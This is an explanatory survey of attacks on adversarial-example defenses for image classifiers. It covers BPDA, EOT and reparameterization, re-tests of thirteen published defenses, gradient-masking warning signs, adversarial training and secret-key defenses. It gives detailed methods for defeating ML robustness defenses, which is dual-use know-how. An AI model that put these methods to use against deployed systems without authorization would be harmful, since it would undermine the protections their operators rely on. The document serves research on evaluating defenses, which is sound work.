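The matrix $J_g(x)$ holds the derivatives of $g$, which measure how fast each cleaned pixel changes as each original pixel changes. The other factor is the ordinary gradient of the unprotected network, which the attacker can compute. If $g$ rounds pixel values, then $J_g(x)$ is zero almost everywhere, so the product is too.

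However, a cleaning step is useful only if it leaves ordinary images more or less as they were, so $g(x) \approx x$. A function that returns its input unchanged has the identity matrix as its derivative. Putting the identity in place of $J_g(x)$ gives

$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)), y) \approx \nabla_z L(f(z), y)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

The attacker cleans the current image, computes the unprotected network's gradient at the cleaned image, and uses that gradient to adjust the uncleaned image.

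One transformation that Guo and colleagues tested reduces each pixel value to 3 bits, or eight possible levels. Suppose the levels are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, the defense rounds to the nearest, and a pixel has the value 0.48. The nearest level is 3/7, or 0.429. Moving the pixel to 0.479 or 0.481 doesn't change that, so the true derivative is zero and the attacker learns nothing from it. With BPDA, the attacker computes the network's gradient at 0.429 instead. If that gradient is positive, projected gradient descent raises the original pixel in steps of 0.01 to 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. Above 0.5 the nearest level is 4/7, or 0.571, so a change of 0.03 to the original pixel changes the network's input by 0.143.

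The approximate gradient is slightly wrong at each step, but Athalye and colleagues found it good enough over many steps. The real cleaning step has to stay in the forward pass, because an attacker who used the identity in both passes would be attacking the network as though it had no cleaning step. Athalye and colleagues report that using a stand-in on both passes failed completely against PixelDefend and was many times less effective against thermometer encoding. With the stand-in on the backward pass only, they cut PixelDefend's accuracy from 46% to 9%. Its authors had dismissed an attack on the whole system because of vanishing gradients and the computation required.

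BPDA can also use a stand-in other than the identity function. Thermometer encoding with ten levels turns the value 0.66 into 1111110000, because the $k$th digit is 1 if the value exceeds $k/10$. Each digit jumps from 0 to 1, so it has no useful derivative. For the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues replaced the jump with a ramp, $\min(\max(x - k/10,\, 0),\, 1)$, which rises steadily once the value passes $k/10$. The designers' attack, which searched among the codes of ones and zeros, had reduced the accuracy of a network trained without adversarial training to 50%. BPDA reduced it to 1% with half the allowed perturbation and to 0% with the full amount.

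### Averaging over random choices

If a defense picks a random transformation $t$ for each image, the attacker wants an image that fools the classifier under most of the transformations it might pick. Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which Athalye had developed with other colleagues in 2017, searches for such an image by following the average gradient:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[L(f(t(x)),y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[\nabla_x L(f(t(x)),y)\right] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x L(f(t_i(x)),y)$$

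Here $T$ is the distribution of transformations, and $t_1,\dots,t_k$ are samples that the attacker draws afresh at every step.

The re-test of Xie and colleagues' defense shows why the fresh draws matter. The defense resizes a 299-by-299-pixel image to a random size from 299 to 330 pixels and places it at random in a 331-pixel frame, which allows 12,528 patterns of size and position. Xie and colleagues tested it against three attackers. The first didn't know about the randomization and attacked the original network. The second knew about it and used one fixed pattern, with the image centered at its original size. The third attacked 21 fixed patterns at once, covering five sizes and up to five positions for each. They wrote that the strongest attack would consider every pattern but was "computationally impossible".

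On Inception-v3, the Carlini–Wagner attack left 96.9% accuracy when the attacker didn't know of the defense, 97.4% when the attacker used one pattern, and 62.9% with 21 patterns. Xie and colleagues took the 62.9% as evidence that the defense held under a very strong attack. Going from one pattern to 21 had also cut accuracy by about a third, which was a reason to try more patterns.

An attacker doesn't need to use all 12,528 patterns at once. Athalye and colleagues found that the attack with 21 patterns produced images overfitted to those 21. They instead sampled from the whole range at each step, which made the network give a wrong answer of their choosing for every image and cut its accuracy to 0%. They counted an attack as successful only if the image fooled the classifier in ten runs out of ten. They also objected in general to assuming limits on an attacker's computing power, because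 making an attack take ten times as long doesn't make a defense more robust.

Breaking Guo and colleagues' transformations took both EOT and BPDA. EOT alone was enough for random cropping, and BPDA alone was enough for JPEG compression and bit reduction. Total variance minimization and quilting are random and have no usable derivative, so Athalye and colleagues averaged BPDA gradients over many draws. Accuracy fell to 0% at the smallest budget Guo and colleagues considered.

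### Searching among images the defense leaves alone

The third technique deals with cleaning steps that are long computations, whose gradients vanish or explode. In Defense-GAN, for example, a generative model $G$ turns a short list of numbers $z$ into an image of a digit. To clean an input $x$, the defense uses many gradient steps to search for the $z$ whose image $G(z)$ is closest to $x$, and then classifies $G(z)$. An attacker who wants a gradient with respect to $x$ has to differentiate through all those steps.

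A change of variable avoids this. The attacker writes the image as $x' = h(z)$, choosing $h$ so that the cleaning step doesn't change its outputs, $g(h(z)) = h(z)$. The defended classifier then gives $f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z))$, and the long computation drops out. For Defense-GAN, $h$ is the generator itself, and Athalye and colleagues solved

$$\text{minimize over } z:\quad \|G(z)-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(G(z))$$

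This is the Carlini–Wagner attack restricted to images that the generator can produce. It succeeded every time, with a mean distortion a little under 50% higher than on an undefended network.

But the equation $g(h(z)) = h(z)$ holds only if the cleaning step finds the closest image exactly. Defense-GAN's search is approximate, so it moved these adversarial examples to other images, and the attack failed against the defense as implemented. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of images, the only partial break in the study. They had shown that the idea behind the defense was unsound, since adversarial examples exist even among the generator's own images, but not how to find them reliably in the working system. In their talk, they offered Defense-GAN to others as a challenge.

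### Whether the papers had claimed white-box robustness

Athalye and colleagues wrote that they judged every paper under the threat model its authors had defined. This holds for the paper by Xie and colleagues. Its introduction claims robustness in white-box settings, and two of its three attackers know the randomization layers and the range of sizes, but not which random pattern the defense will pick. The EOT attack relies on the same knowledge. Xie and colleagues had assumed a well-informed attacker but tested their defense with a weak attack method.

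The description fits Guo and colleagues' work much less well. They cited Kerckhoffs to criticize defenses that assume a particular kind of attack, and they looked for defenses that remain effective when "the adversary has information on the defense strategy". But the attacker in their gray-box tests has the network's architecture and weights and "is unaware of the defense strategy". In a later experiment, they gave the attacker a network retrained on transformed images but still withheld the transformation that the defense applies to each input. At one point they called this setting "white-box". They left it to future work to study attacks designed to get around the transformations.

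Guo and colleagues also compared their defense with a network that used an early form of adversarial training. Against the DeepFool attack, which looks for a small change that crosses the boundary between two classes, their best combination kept 51.5% accuracy and the other network kept 1.8%. They acknowledged that the comparison favored their defense because the attacker did not know the transformation, whereas the other network had no comparable secret.

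Athalye and colleagues state that Guo and colleagues "do not succeed in white-box attacks", which suggests that Guo and colleagues had tried such attacks against the whole defense, but they reported none. In their abstract, they claim only to stop 60% of gray-box and 90% of black-box attacks. The 0% result doesn't contradict those measurements, but it does refute their argument that even an attacker who knew the defense's random, non-differentiable steps would struggle to get around them. "White-box claim" therefore fits what Guo and colleagues hoped to achieve but not anything they tested. They replied in private correspondence that the defense may be stronger against an attacker who lacks complete information about the quilting process.

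Ma and colleagues also replied, saying that they had not intended their score as a defense. But they had argued that it detects adversarial examples reliably, and had tried without success to evade it by adding a penalty for the score to the Carlini–Wagner attack. The score depends on which images are an input's nearest neighbors, and the attack was designed to change the distances to the current neighbors even though other images could become the nearest. Athalye and colleagues instead made high-confidence adversarial examples without considering the detector, which classified 97% of them as harmless, compared with 98% of ordinary images.

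### Five warning signs

A sound attack could not produce any of the following results, so each one suggests that an attack has failed because of bad gradients. Athalye and colleagues write that every gradient-masking defense they knew of showed at least one. Several of the ICLR papers contained such results in their own experiments.

1. A one-step attack beats an iterative one. Many small steps should find anything that one large step can, so the iterative attack has probably got stuck. When the attacker did not know about the defense of Xie and colleagues, the one-step fast gradient sign method cut Inception-v3 to 52%, while DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack left it at 97% or more. The comparison is not exact, because the one-step attack used a fixed budget and the other two look for the smallest change. Xie and colleagues explained the difference by saying that iterative attacks overfit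 to the network they target, and counted it in favor of the defense.

2. A black-box attack beats a white-box one. The designers of thermometer encoding reported 80% accuracy against their white-box attack. Adversarial examples that they transferred from a network without the encoding cut it to 67%.

3. An attack with no limit on the size of the change succeeds less than 100% of the time. The Carlini–Wagner attack sets no limit, yet the designers of Defense-GAN fooled at most 30% of images with it.

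4. Random search finds adversarial examples where gradients find none. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget.

5. A larger budget does not raise the success rate. Guo and colleagues observed that accuracy with quilting "hardly deteriorates" as the changes grow, and presented this as a strength.

Athalye and colleagues' own results include a small anomaly, in which accuracy is higher at a larger attack budget. Their summary gives 5% accuracy for the Ma detector at a budget of 0.031, but their appendix gives 2% at 0.015. If both figures come from the same setup, the true accuracy at the larger budget is at most 2%.

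### An error in the attack on activation pruning

In their talk, Athalye and colleagues said that they had reproduced the original claims against the original attacks and had shown their results to the papers' authors, but that they could still have made mistakes and anyone could check their code. One of the designers of stochastic activation pruning later found an error. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020) reports that the 2018 study had attacked a weakened copy of the defense.

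Stochastic activation pruning draws units from a layer at random, with replacement, and sets every unit it never draws to zero. A unit's chance of selection in a single draw, $p_j$, is proportional to the size of its output. After $r$ draws, the chance that the defense keeps it is

$$q_j = 1-(1-p_j)^r$$

The designers set $r$ to the number of units in the layer and averaged the network's answers over several runs. Carlini left out the averaging in the 2018 copy, so he had to double $r$ to reach the reported 83% accuracy on clean images. In a layer of 100 units, a unit of average size has $p_j = 0.01$, so the defense has a 63% chance of keeping it after 100 draws and an 87% chance after 200. The copy therefore dropped far fewer units and was less random than the real defense.

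The 2018 attack no longer worked against the correct version. Even with over 10,000 steps, it produced the attacker's chosen wrong answer less than half the time. To check for gradient masking, Dhillon and Carlini made adversarial examples on the same network without pruning and tried them on the defended one, where 70% succeeded. Since an attack that ignored the defense had done better than one aimed at it, they tried BPDA, keeping pruning on the forward pass but using the unpruned network on the backward pass. This reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

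The 2018 verdict was therefore correct, but for two years the evidence for it came from a different, weaker defense. Carlini took sole responsibility for the error, and he and Dhillon wrote that the need for a different value of $r$ should have revealed it. They found the mistake only because both teams had released their code. They also warned that BPDA uses an incorrect gradient and often weakens attacks when testers apply it carelessly.

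### Why adversarial training survived

Mądry and colleagues' version of adversarial training chooses the network's weights $\theta$ by solving

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the defender solves the outer minimization. For each batch of training images, training uses projected gradient descent with the current weights to search for the permitted changes $\delta$ that most increase the loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. Training therefore already includes an attacker who knows the whole system. The finished defense is an ordinary network with different weights, and it has no cleaning step or random draw that a tester could leave out of the attack.

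Earlier adversarial training had been less successful. Goodfellow and Papernot explain that developers usually trained against one-step attacks that took little compute, and the resulting networks resisted those attacks but usually failed against iterative ones. They found that this training had accidentally masked gradients. For example, the early version that Guo and colleagues used for comparison kept 69% accuracy against the fast gradient sign method but only 5% when the attack repeated the step.

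The robustness of thermometer encoding also depends on the training attack. Its designers combined it with adversarial training, but generated the training examples with their own attack on the codes. The resulting network had 30% accuracy under BPDA, well below the 47% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of the training attack. Adding PixelDefend to adversarial training neither increased nor reduced robustness.

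Guo and colleagues had listed differentiability as a disadvantage of adversarially trained networks, because it means that standard attacks apply to them. Differentiability also made the 47% more credible than the higher figures for other defenses. The attacks had useful gradients and succeeded on a good share of images, and Mądry and colleagues had themselves tested for all the warning signs. In their talk, Athalye and colleagues said they had not been able to break the defense at all.

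The protection was still limited. Accuracy under attack was 47%, while the study's undefended CIFAR-10 network classified 95% of clean images correctly. Athalye and colleagues noted that other researchers had found adversarial training difficult on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and that training against small changes to every pixel gives only limited robustness when the attacker measures change in another way. Results also varied between versions of the method. At a budget of 0.015, Na and colleagues' variant kept 16% accuracy, while Mądry and colleagues' network kept over 70%.

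## Thirteen defenses that had already been tested adaptively, 2020

After the re-tests of 2017 and 2018, more designers began attacking their own defenses before publishing them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Mądry examined how good those attacks were by re-testing thirteen recent defenses from three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The designers had all claimed white-box robustness, so the attacker in the re-tests had full access. Every defense lost a substantial part of its reported robustness, and most turned out to add none to the model they protected.

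The figures below are robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 8/255, unless the table says otherwise.

| Defense | How it works | Original result | Result of the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | Keeps only the largest values in each layer | 50.7% with adversarial training, 13.1% without | 0.16% and 0% |
| The Odds are Odd | Rejects images whose scores shift under noise | Detects 71.4% of attacks | Detects none |
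| Mixup Inference | Blends each image with random others | About 57% | 43.9% |
| Generative classifiers | Scores each class with a generative model and rejects unusual scores | Above 0% even with a budget of 25/255 | 0% |
| Sparse Fourier transform | Compresses the image (MNIST) | Over 75% with 55 pixels changed | Median attack changes 14.8 pixels, against 15 with no defense |
| Rethinking softmax cross-entropy | Trains the network with a different loss | 24% | Under 0.5% |
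| Error-correcting codes | Combines many two-way classifiers | 57% | Under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Trains several networks to differ from each other | 48% (budget 0.01) | 0% |
| EMPIR | Takes a majority vote of three networks with different numerical precision | 13.5% (budget 0.1) | 1.5% (budget 0.031) |
| Temporal dependency | Compares the transcript of part of a recording with the transcript of the whole | Attacks often failed even with no limit on the change | Always evaded, with a median change of 46, against 41 with no defense |
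| ME-Net | Drops random pixels and reconstructs the image | 50% with adversarial training, 35% without | 32% and 15% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Trains one detector for each class | 55% and 30% for two versions | 37% and 11% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Rejects images that are sensitive to noise or too far from a class boundary | Attacks succeeded 8.5% or 32% of the time, depending on the loss (budget 0.1) | 0% |

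Tramèr and colleagues write that almost all the designers had run adaptive attacks, but their accounts of the individual papers suggest that fewer had. They found no adaptive attack in the papers on the Fourier transform and softmax cross-entropy, and no explicit one in the EMPIR paper. In the shorter conference version, they also list the paper on error-correcting codes as lacking one. For k-Winners-Take-All and ensemble diversity, they describe only standard attacks. The designers of the other seven defenses had adapted attacks to them, so those seven are the best evidence on whether such a test is enough.

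### How the team chose the defenses

Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses by two criteria. One of the three conferences had to have accepted the paper, which meant that independent reviewers had found it interesting and sound. The defense also had to illustrate a distinct idea, so if two defenses shared an idea or seemed likely to fail in the same situations, the team took only one. They reported on every defense they had selected, so they did not pick the thirteen for having failed. They expected at least one, asymmetrical adversarial training, to withstand their attacks.

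The team chose the thirteen defenses for variety, which gives a rare idea as much weight as a common one, and three of the thirteen papers have the same first author. The study therefore can't be used to estimate what share of published defenses would fail. With a random sample, the result would have been good evidence about other published defenses, because if a fifth of them were sound, a random thirteen would include at least one sound defense about 95% of the time. The study does show, across many kinds of design, that a defense can pass peer review and an adaptive test by its own designers and still be much weaker than they report.

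The results also apply only to attackers with full access. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) treats it as an open question whether defenses that fail against such attackers might still hold against adaptive attackers without that access. Tramèr and colleagues also do not claim that the underlying ideas are worthless. They found, for example, that the network inside ME-Net kept about 10% accuracy when they removed the reconstruction step and attacked it directly, although its designers had not trained it on adversarial examples.

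### k-Winners-Take-All

Most image networks pass the outputs of each layer through a function called ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, replaced ReLU with a function that keeps the $k$ largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. They set $k$ to a fixed share of the layer's values, usually 10% or 20%.

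Suppose a layer has three outputs, 3.00, 2.01 and 2.00, and $k$ is 2. The next layer receives 3.00, 2.01 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the last output to 2.02, the next layer receives 3.00, 0 and 2.02. Its output jumps because the second and third units have different weights attached to them. Xiao and colleagues proved that, in a wide enough layer, even small changes to the input will very probably cause such a switch. The gradient does not exist at a jump, and between jumps it gives no information about the output beyond the next one.

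They knew about the 2018 study and hid the gradients deliberately. They wanted a network whose adversarial examples were "evasive rather than eliminated". They argued that BPDA would not work on a k-Winners-Take-All network because they knew of no smooth function that approximates the whole network, and because the errors from approximating every layer would accumulate.

Their tests used standard attacks from a public software library, including projected gradient descent with 40 steps. With adversarial training, the lowest accuracy under any attack was 50.7%, compared with 43.6% for the same network with ReLU. Without adversarial training, the figures were 13.1% and 0%. They also checked for one of the warning signs from 2018, a black-box attack that works better than a white-box one. They trained a second copy of the network, made adversarial examples on it and transferred them to the first.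 The first network classified 67.2% of the transferred examples correctly, so the white-box attacks were stronger.

This check relied on a poorly chosen black-box attack. Xiao and colleagues called transfer from an independently trained copy the strongest black-box attack available. Tramèr and colleagues reply that transfer attacks are often weak, because two networks with the same design can differ greatly inside if they start training from different random weights. They estimate that the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so these attacks cannot refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less. An attacker can learn more by querying the defended network itself.

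The team first ran projected gradient descent with 400 steps on the released models. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted the loss along a random direction from a clean image, changing it by at most 0.1%. The loss stayed roughly constant, jumped to a new level and stayed constant again. A gradient computed on one of these plateaus gives no information about the jump at its edge.

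Their solution was to compare the loss at points further apart. An attacker can do this by adding random noise $\delta$ to the image, subtracting the same noise from it, and seeing which of the two has the higher loss. A standard estimate of this kind, with $M/2$ pairs of points, is

$$g(x) = \frac{1}{M\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2}\bigl[L(f(x+\delta_j),y)-L(f(x-\delta_j),y)\bigr]\,\delta_j$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the loss is 1 on one side of a jump and 3 on the other, the gradient can be zero on both sides, but the difference of 2 still shows which way to go. The paper describes its attack as using finite differences like these, although the formula it prints averages gradients at the noisy points, which by itself would miss the jumps.

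The attack ran for 100 steps and sampled 20,000 noisy points per step, with noise of standard deviation 8/255. It cut accuracy from 13.1% to 0% without adversarial training and from about 50% to 0.16% with it. Two million noisy points per image take a lot of computation, but the threat model allows it. The team left open whether a smooth approximation exists. Xiao and colleagues may have been right that BPDA has none to use here, but an attacker with full access can ignore the gradients.

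The 0.16% also means that the defense undid the benefit of adversarial training, as thermometer encoding partly did in the 2018 study. Xiao and colleagues generated their training examples with a weak attack, only eight steps of projected gradient descent, and Tramèr and colleagues found that several other combined defenses were also trained against weak attacks.

### The Odds are Odd

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, proposed a detector that adds random noise to an image and measures how the network's logits change. They had observed that noise partly undoes an adversarial change and moves the logits back toward the correct class, but causes no such drift in ordinary images.

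If the network assigns an image $x$ to class $y$, let $m_i(x) = z(x)_y - z(x)_i$ be the lead of that class over another class $i$, where $z$ gives the logits. Leaving out a normalization step, the detector computes the average lead lost to noise,

$$\bar\Delta_i(x) = m_i(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\left[m_i(x+\delta)\right]$$

and rejects the image if this exceeds a threshold for any $i$.

Roth and colleagues reported that their detector caught 99% of projected gradient descent attacks on CIFAR-10, with under 1% false alarms. They also tested an attacker who knew about the noise and, at each step, followed the gradient of the classification loss averaged over 100 noisy copies of the image. The detector still caught 71.4% of these attacks, with 4.5% false alarms. Roth and colleagues wrote in their introduction that an attacker aware of the defense cannot evade it, which overstated even their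 own result, since 28.6% of these attacks got through.

Roth and colleagues had taken this attack from the 2017 study of ten detectors, where averaging over random choices had beaten the dropout detector. They wrote that the study had established such averaging as the optimal strategy against randomized defenses. A stable wrong answer was enough to evade the dropout detector, but evading the new one takes more than that, because it measures a difference between two leads.

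Suppose the threshold is 2. An ordinary image might have a lead of 8 without noise and 7 with it, a drop of 1, and pass. Projected gradient descent keeps increasing the network's loss after the network has given a wrong answer, so it might produce a lead of 30 that noise reduces to 24. That drop of 6 is above the threshold, so the defense detects the image. The Carlini–Wagner attack stops close to the original image, where the wrong class is barely ahead. Its lead might be 0.1 without noise and −5 with it, and the defense detects that drop of 5.1 too. Averaging over noise makes the wrong answer more stable, but it does not stop the attack from creating an abnormally large lead.

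Tramèr and colleagues concluded that an adversarial image should be about as confident, and about as resistant to noise, as an ordinary one. They picked an ordinary image $x_t$ from a different class and searched for a permitted image $x'$ with the same logits:

$$\text{minimize}\quad \|z(x')-z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

This fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. A slower version of the detector, which uses ten kinds of noise, caught 10%. The team then averaged the new objective over noise, as EOT prescribes, and the detector caught none, a lower rate than its false alarms on clean images. Roth and colleagues had also averaged over noise, so the difference was the new objective. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran had independently presented a very similar attack in *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019).

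Tramèr and colleagues expected their attack to do poorly if the detector were combined with an adversarially trained network, because other researchers had found it hard to match the logits of a different class on such a network. They did not test this combination.

### Consistent loss functions

Many earlier attacks failed because the loss was hard to optimize. The jumps in k-Winners-Take-All are an extreme case. Tramèr and colleagues describe a deeper problem, in which even a perfect optimizer can fail because the best possible value of the loss does not correspond to a successful attack. They call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack.

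One of their cases comes from asymmetrical adversarial training. In one version of this defense, each class has its own detector. The defense answers with the class whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the image if that score is too low. The designers' attack maximized the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the correct answer is "cat", the defense rejects scores below 3, and the attacker may choose between two altered images:

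| Altered image | Cat score | Dog score | Ship score | Designers' loss | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 1 | 9 | Cat |
| B | 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 | Dog |

An optimizer that perfectly maximizes the designers' loss chooses A because 9 is more than 5. The defense still classifies A as "cat", so the attack fails even though B would have succeeded. If the attacker instead maximizes the dog score minus the highest other score, A gets −1 and B gets 1, so the optimizer picks B.

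The re-test used a loss of this second kind. For each of the nine wrong classes, the attack first raised that class's score until it led by a small margin, then raised it further to get past the rejection threshold. The team kept the best result for each image. Accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, slightly below what adversarial training achieves alone. In the other version of the defense, a separate classifier gives the answer and only the detector for that answer can reject the image. The designers' attack on this version did not specifically target that detector, and targeting it cut accuracy from 30% to 11%.

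More computation does not fix an inconsistent loss and may not reveal the problem. Roth and colleagues had varied their standard attack from 10 to 1,000 steps and found that the detection rate hardly changed, so the attack had probably converged. But it had converged on images that the model classified with high confidence, which made them easy to detect.

Consistency is not strictly necessary, however. EMPIR takes a majority vote of three networks, and the team attacked the average of their probabilities. If two networks each give a wrong class 51% and the third gives it 0%, that class wins the vote with an average of only 34%. The loss therefore undervalues some successful attacks. The attack still cut accuracy to 1.5%, so the team did not look for a better loss.

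### Attacking the whole defense

Pang, Xu and Zhu (2019), in *Mixup Inference*, blended each input $x$ with randomly chosen clean images before classifying it:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)s$$

Here $s$ is the random image and $\lambda$ is 0.6 in the version the team re-tested. The defense averages the network's answers over several blends. An adversarial change of 8/255 shrinks to 4.8/255 in each blend, and it acts on a different image each time. Pang and colleagues expected this variety to make adaptive attacks harder.

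The defended network had 63.4% accuracy against an attacker unaware of the blending and about 57% against the paper's own adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues took the small difference as a warning, since knowing the defense should usually help an attacker a great deal. The paper described the adaptive attack in two different ways, and the released code showed which one the evaluation had used. It ran several separate attacks on an image and averaged the resulting adversarial examples, which was unlikely to produce an effective attack because none of the separate attacks accounted for the blending.

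At each of its 50 steps, the attack in the re-test blended the current image with fresh random images and followed the gradient through the whole process. It reduced accuracy to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same network without the defense. The team did not try more steps or repeated attempts because the blending made them slow, so the remaining gap of 1.4 percentage points may not be real.

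ME-Net failed in a similar way. Its designers had used BPDA to get past the reconstruction step, but computed the gradient at each step for only one random choice of dropped pixels. Averaging the gradient over 40 choices cut accuracy from 35% to 15%. The adversarially trained version fell from 50% to 32%, while the same network with adversarial training alone had over 40%.

The Fourier defense took even less work to break. Its designers had made adversarial examples for an unprotected network and shown that compressing them removed the effect. Every step of the compression already had a usable derivative. Once the team included the compression in the attack, the median number of pixels it had to change was about the same as for an undefended network. The original claim was implausible in any case, because the designers had reported over 75% accuracy with 55 changed pixels, and other researchers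 had shown that changing 25 can be enough to make people read a digit differently.

### Finding the part that matters

A simple attack can break a complicated defense. The generative classifier uses three networks, computes each class score from four terms and then checks whether the scores look unusual. Its designers tested it by attacking all these parts together. Tramèr and colleagues compared the terms and found that only one varied much between classes. Attacking that term alone brought accuracy below 5%, and the final check caught only 10% of the successful attacks on CIFAR-10. A second attack, which also evaded the check, succeeded every time. It matched the image's internal features to those of an ordinary image from another class, much as they had matched logits when attacking the Odds detector.

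They also found that the generative classifier, when given the same unaltered digit repeatedly, got it wrong 5% to 10% of the time because of its random choices. An attacker could resubmit an unaltered image until the classifier got it wrong. Using more random samples per image would fix this but make the classifier slower.

The error-correcting defense applied an exponential function and then a logarithm, which nearly cancel each other out mathematically but make gradients unstable on a computer. Removing these steps and changing the loss reduced accuracy from 57% to below 20%. Targeting each wrong class in turn and restarting from several random points reduced it to below 5%. The designers had reported almost 40% accuracy at a perturbation budget large enough to turn every image grey. They saw the decline to 40% as evidence against gradient masking, but accuracy that high at such a large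 budget pointed to masking.

Tramèr and colleagues say perhaps their most important lesson is to keep attacks simple, since each addition to plain gradient descent is another place for a mistake. *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* combined four loss terms in one attack, two of them with BPDA. Its code also left out the step that takes the sign of the gradient. Without that step, the attack hardly changes the input when the network is confident, because the gradient of the usual loss can then be 100,000 times smaller than when the network is unsure.

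The defense flags images that are either sensitive to noise or too far from a class boundary. The team first made a high-confidence adversarial example, then searched along the line between it and the original image for a point that passed both checks. If a point resisted noise but was too far from the boundary, they moved toward the original. If it was close enough but sensitive to noise, they moved back toward the adversarial example. They halved the interval each time and usually found an image that the defense accepted and the classifier got wrong.

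Sometimes a standard attack only needs to run for more steps. The ensemble-diversity paper reported results for many attacks, but several were close variants of projected gradient descent, run for only ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps cut it to 10%. Three attempts per image brought it to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back toward the original, succeeded on the remaining images.

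### Why an old adaptive attack is not enough

Tramèr and colleagues observed that designers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. Such an attack may be only another static attack against the new defense. Roth and colleagues reused the attack on the dropout detector in this way.

They suspect that earlier re-tests, including their own, had encouraged the habit. Those papers usually showed the final attack but not how the researchers had found it or which attempts had failed. In the 2020 paper, they therefore record their first impressions, hypotheses and unsuccessful attacks for each defense. They introduce no major new technique like those of 2018, and they conclude that the remaining problem was method, because the tools for a proper test already existed.

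They also warn against using their own attacks as templates. Their informal rule is that for any attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. For example, a designer who expects attackers to average over noise can look for the unusual confidence this produces. Withstanding an old attack is therefore a useful check, but the main test should target the new defense's own weak points.

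### The designers' replies and the claim about automation

Before publication, the team contacted the designers of all thirteen defenses and offered them code or adversarial examples. Twelve groups replied and acknowledged that the attacks worked, and one did not respond. These replies matter because the 2018 study had attacked a faulty copy of one defense, and nobody noticed for two years. This time, the team had the designers' code for every defense and in most cases attacked their trained models.

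Tramèr and colleagues also concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". No single strategy had worked on all thirteen defenses, and they argued that people would always have to design the attack for each new one. They compared their results with those of AutoAttack, a set of standard attacks that runs without manual adjustment and was then the state of the art. Its creators had tested it on four of the same defenses. It only partly succeeded against two of them, which the hand-made attacks broke completely. It also could not be applied directly to defenses that detect and reject images.

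This comparison supports only the narrower claim that one automated tool was not a sufficient test in 2020. The informal rule about defenses built to stop a known attack does not settle the broader question either, because it concerns a fixed attack, not a program that designs a new attack for each defense. Within a year, researchers were pursuing such a program in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021).

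## Image defenses that rely on a secret key or on randomness

In the 2020 re-tests, the attacker knew everything about each defense except how its random choices would turn out. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a defender may also keep a key secret, and since 2018 several groups have tried to protect image classifiers with such a key.

### What a defender may keep secret

In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues write that a legitimate secret generally meets two conditions. The defender must be able to replace it easily after a leak, which requires an efficient way to generate a new one. An attacker who queries the system should not be able to extract any information about the secret.

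They illustrate the second condition with a secret that fails it, a fixed random vector added to a network's output. Suppose the network gives three classes the scores 5, 2 and 1 for some image, and the secret vector is (3, −1, 4), so the output is 8, 1 and 5. An attacker who knows the network can compute the original scores and subtract them from the output. This reveals the vector after a single query and lets the attacker correct every later output. The defender could easily choose a new vector, but one more query would reveal that too.

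If the defender instead draws a new vector for every image, the subtraction reveals only the vector used for an image the system has already classified. Carlini and colleagues consider this randomness consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, as long as the attacker knows the distribution the vectors come from.

A secret can meet both conditions and still not stop attacks. Xie and colleagues resized each image using a fresh random draw, but the model's accuracy fell to 0% once the attacker averaged over draws (EOT). Other proposals keep too much secret. *Blind Pre-Processing* (2018) uses keys but also hides the design of the layer that processes an image before the network, and a leaked design is much harder to replace than a leaked key.

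### A secret order for the pixels

Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, based a defense explicitly on Kerckhoffs's second requirement. They complained that in earlier defenses the attacker usually knew everything the defender knew. Their attacker knows the system's architecture, has the training and test data, and sees the class assigned to each input, but lacks the secret key. They set aside the white-box case, in which the attacker knows everything, arguing that no algorithm is secure without some secret and that defenses against such an attacker would rarely be useful in practice.

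The key fixes a random order for the 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 image. The defense puts the pixels of every image in that order, in training and in use, and passes the result to an ordinary network. With four pixels, for example, the key might turn (a, b, c, d) into (c, a, d, b). A person would see only noise, but a network can learn from such images because each pixel always ends up in the same place. Taran and colleagues intended every device, such as a self-driving car, to have its own key and therefore its own trained network.

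They tested the defense on 1,000 images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The table gives the percentage of images that each network got wrong. The Carlini–Wagner figures cover three ways of measuring the size of a change.

| Data and attack | Ordinary network, no attack | Ordinary network, attacked | Keyed network, no attack | Keyed network, attacked |
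|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 1% | 100% | 3% | 9% to 15% |
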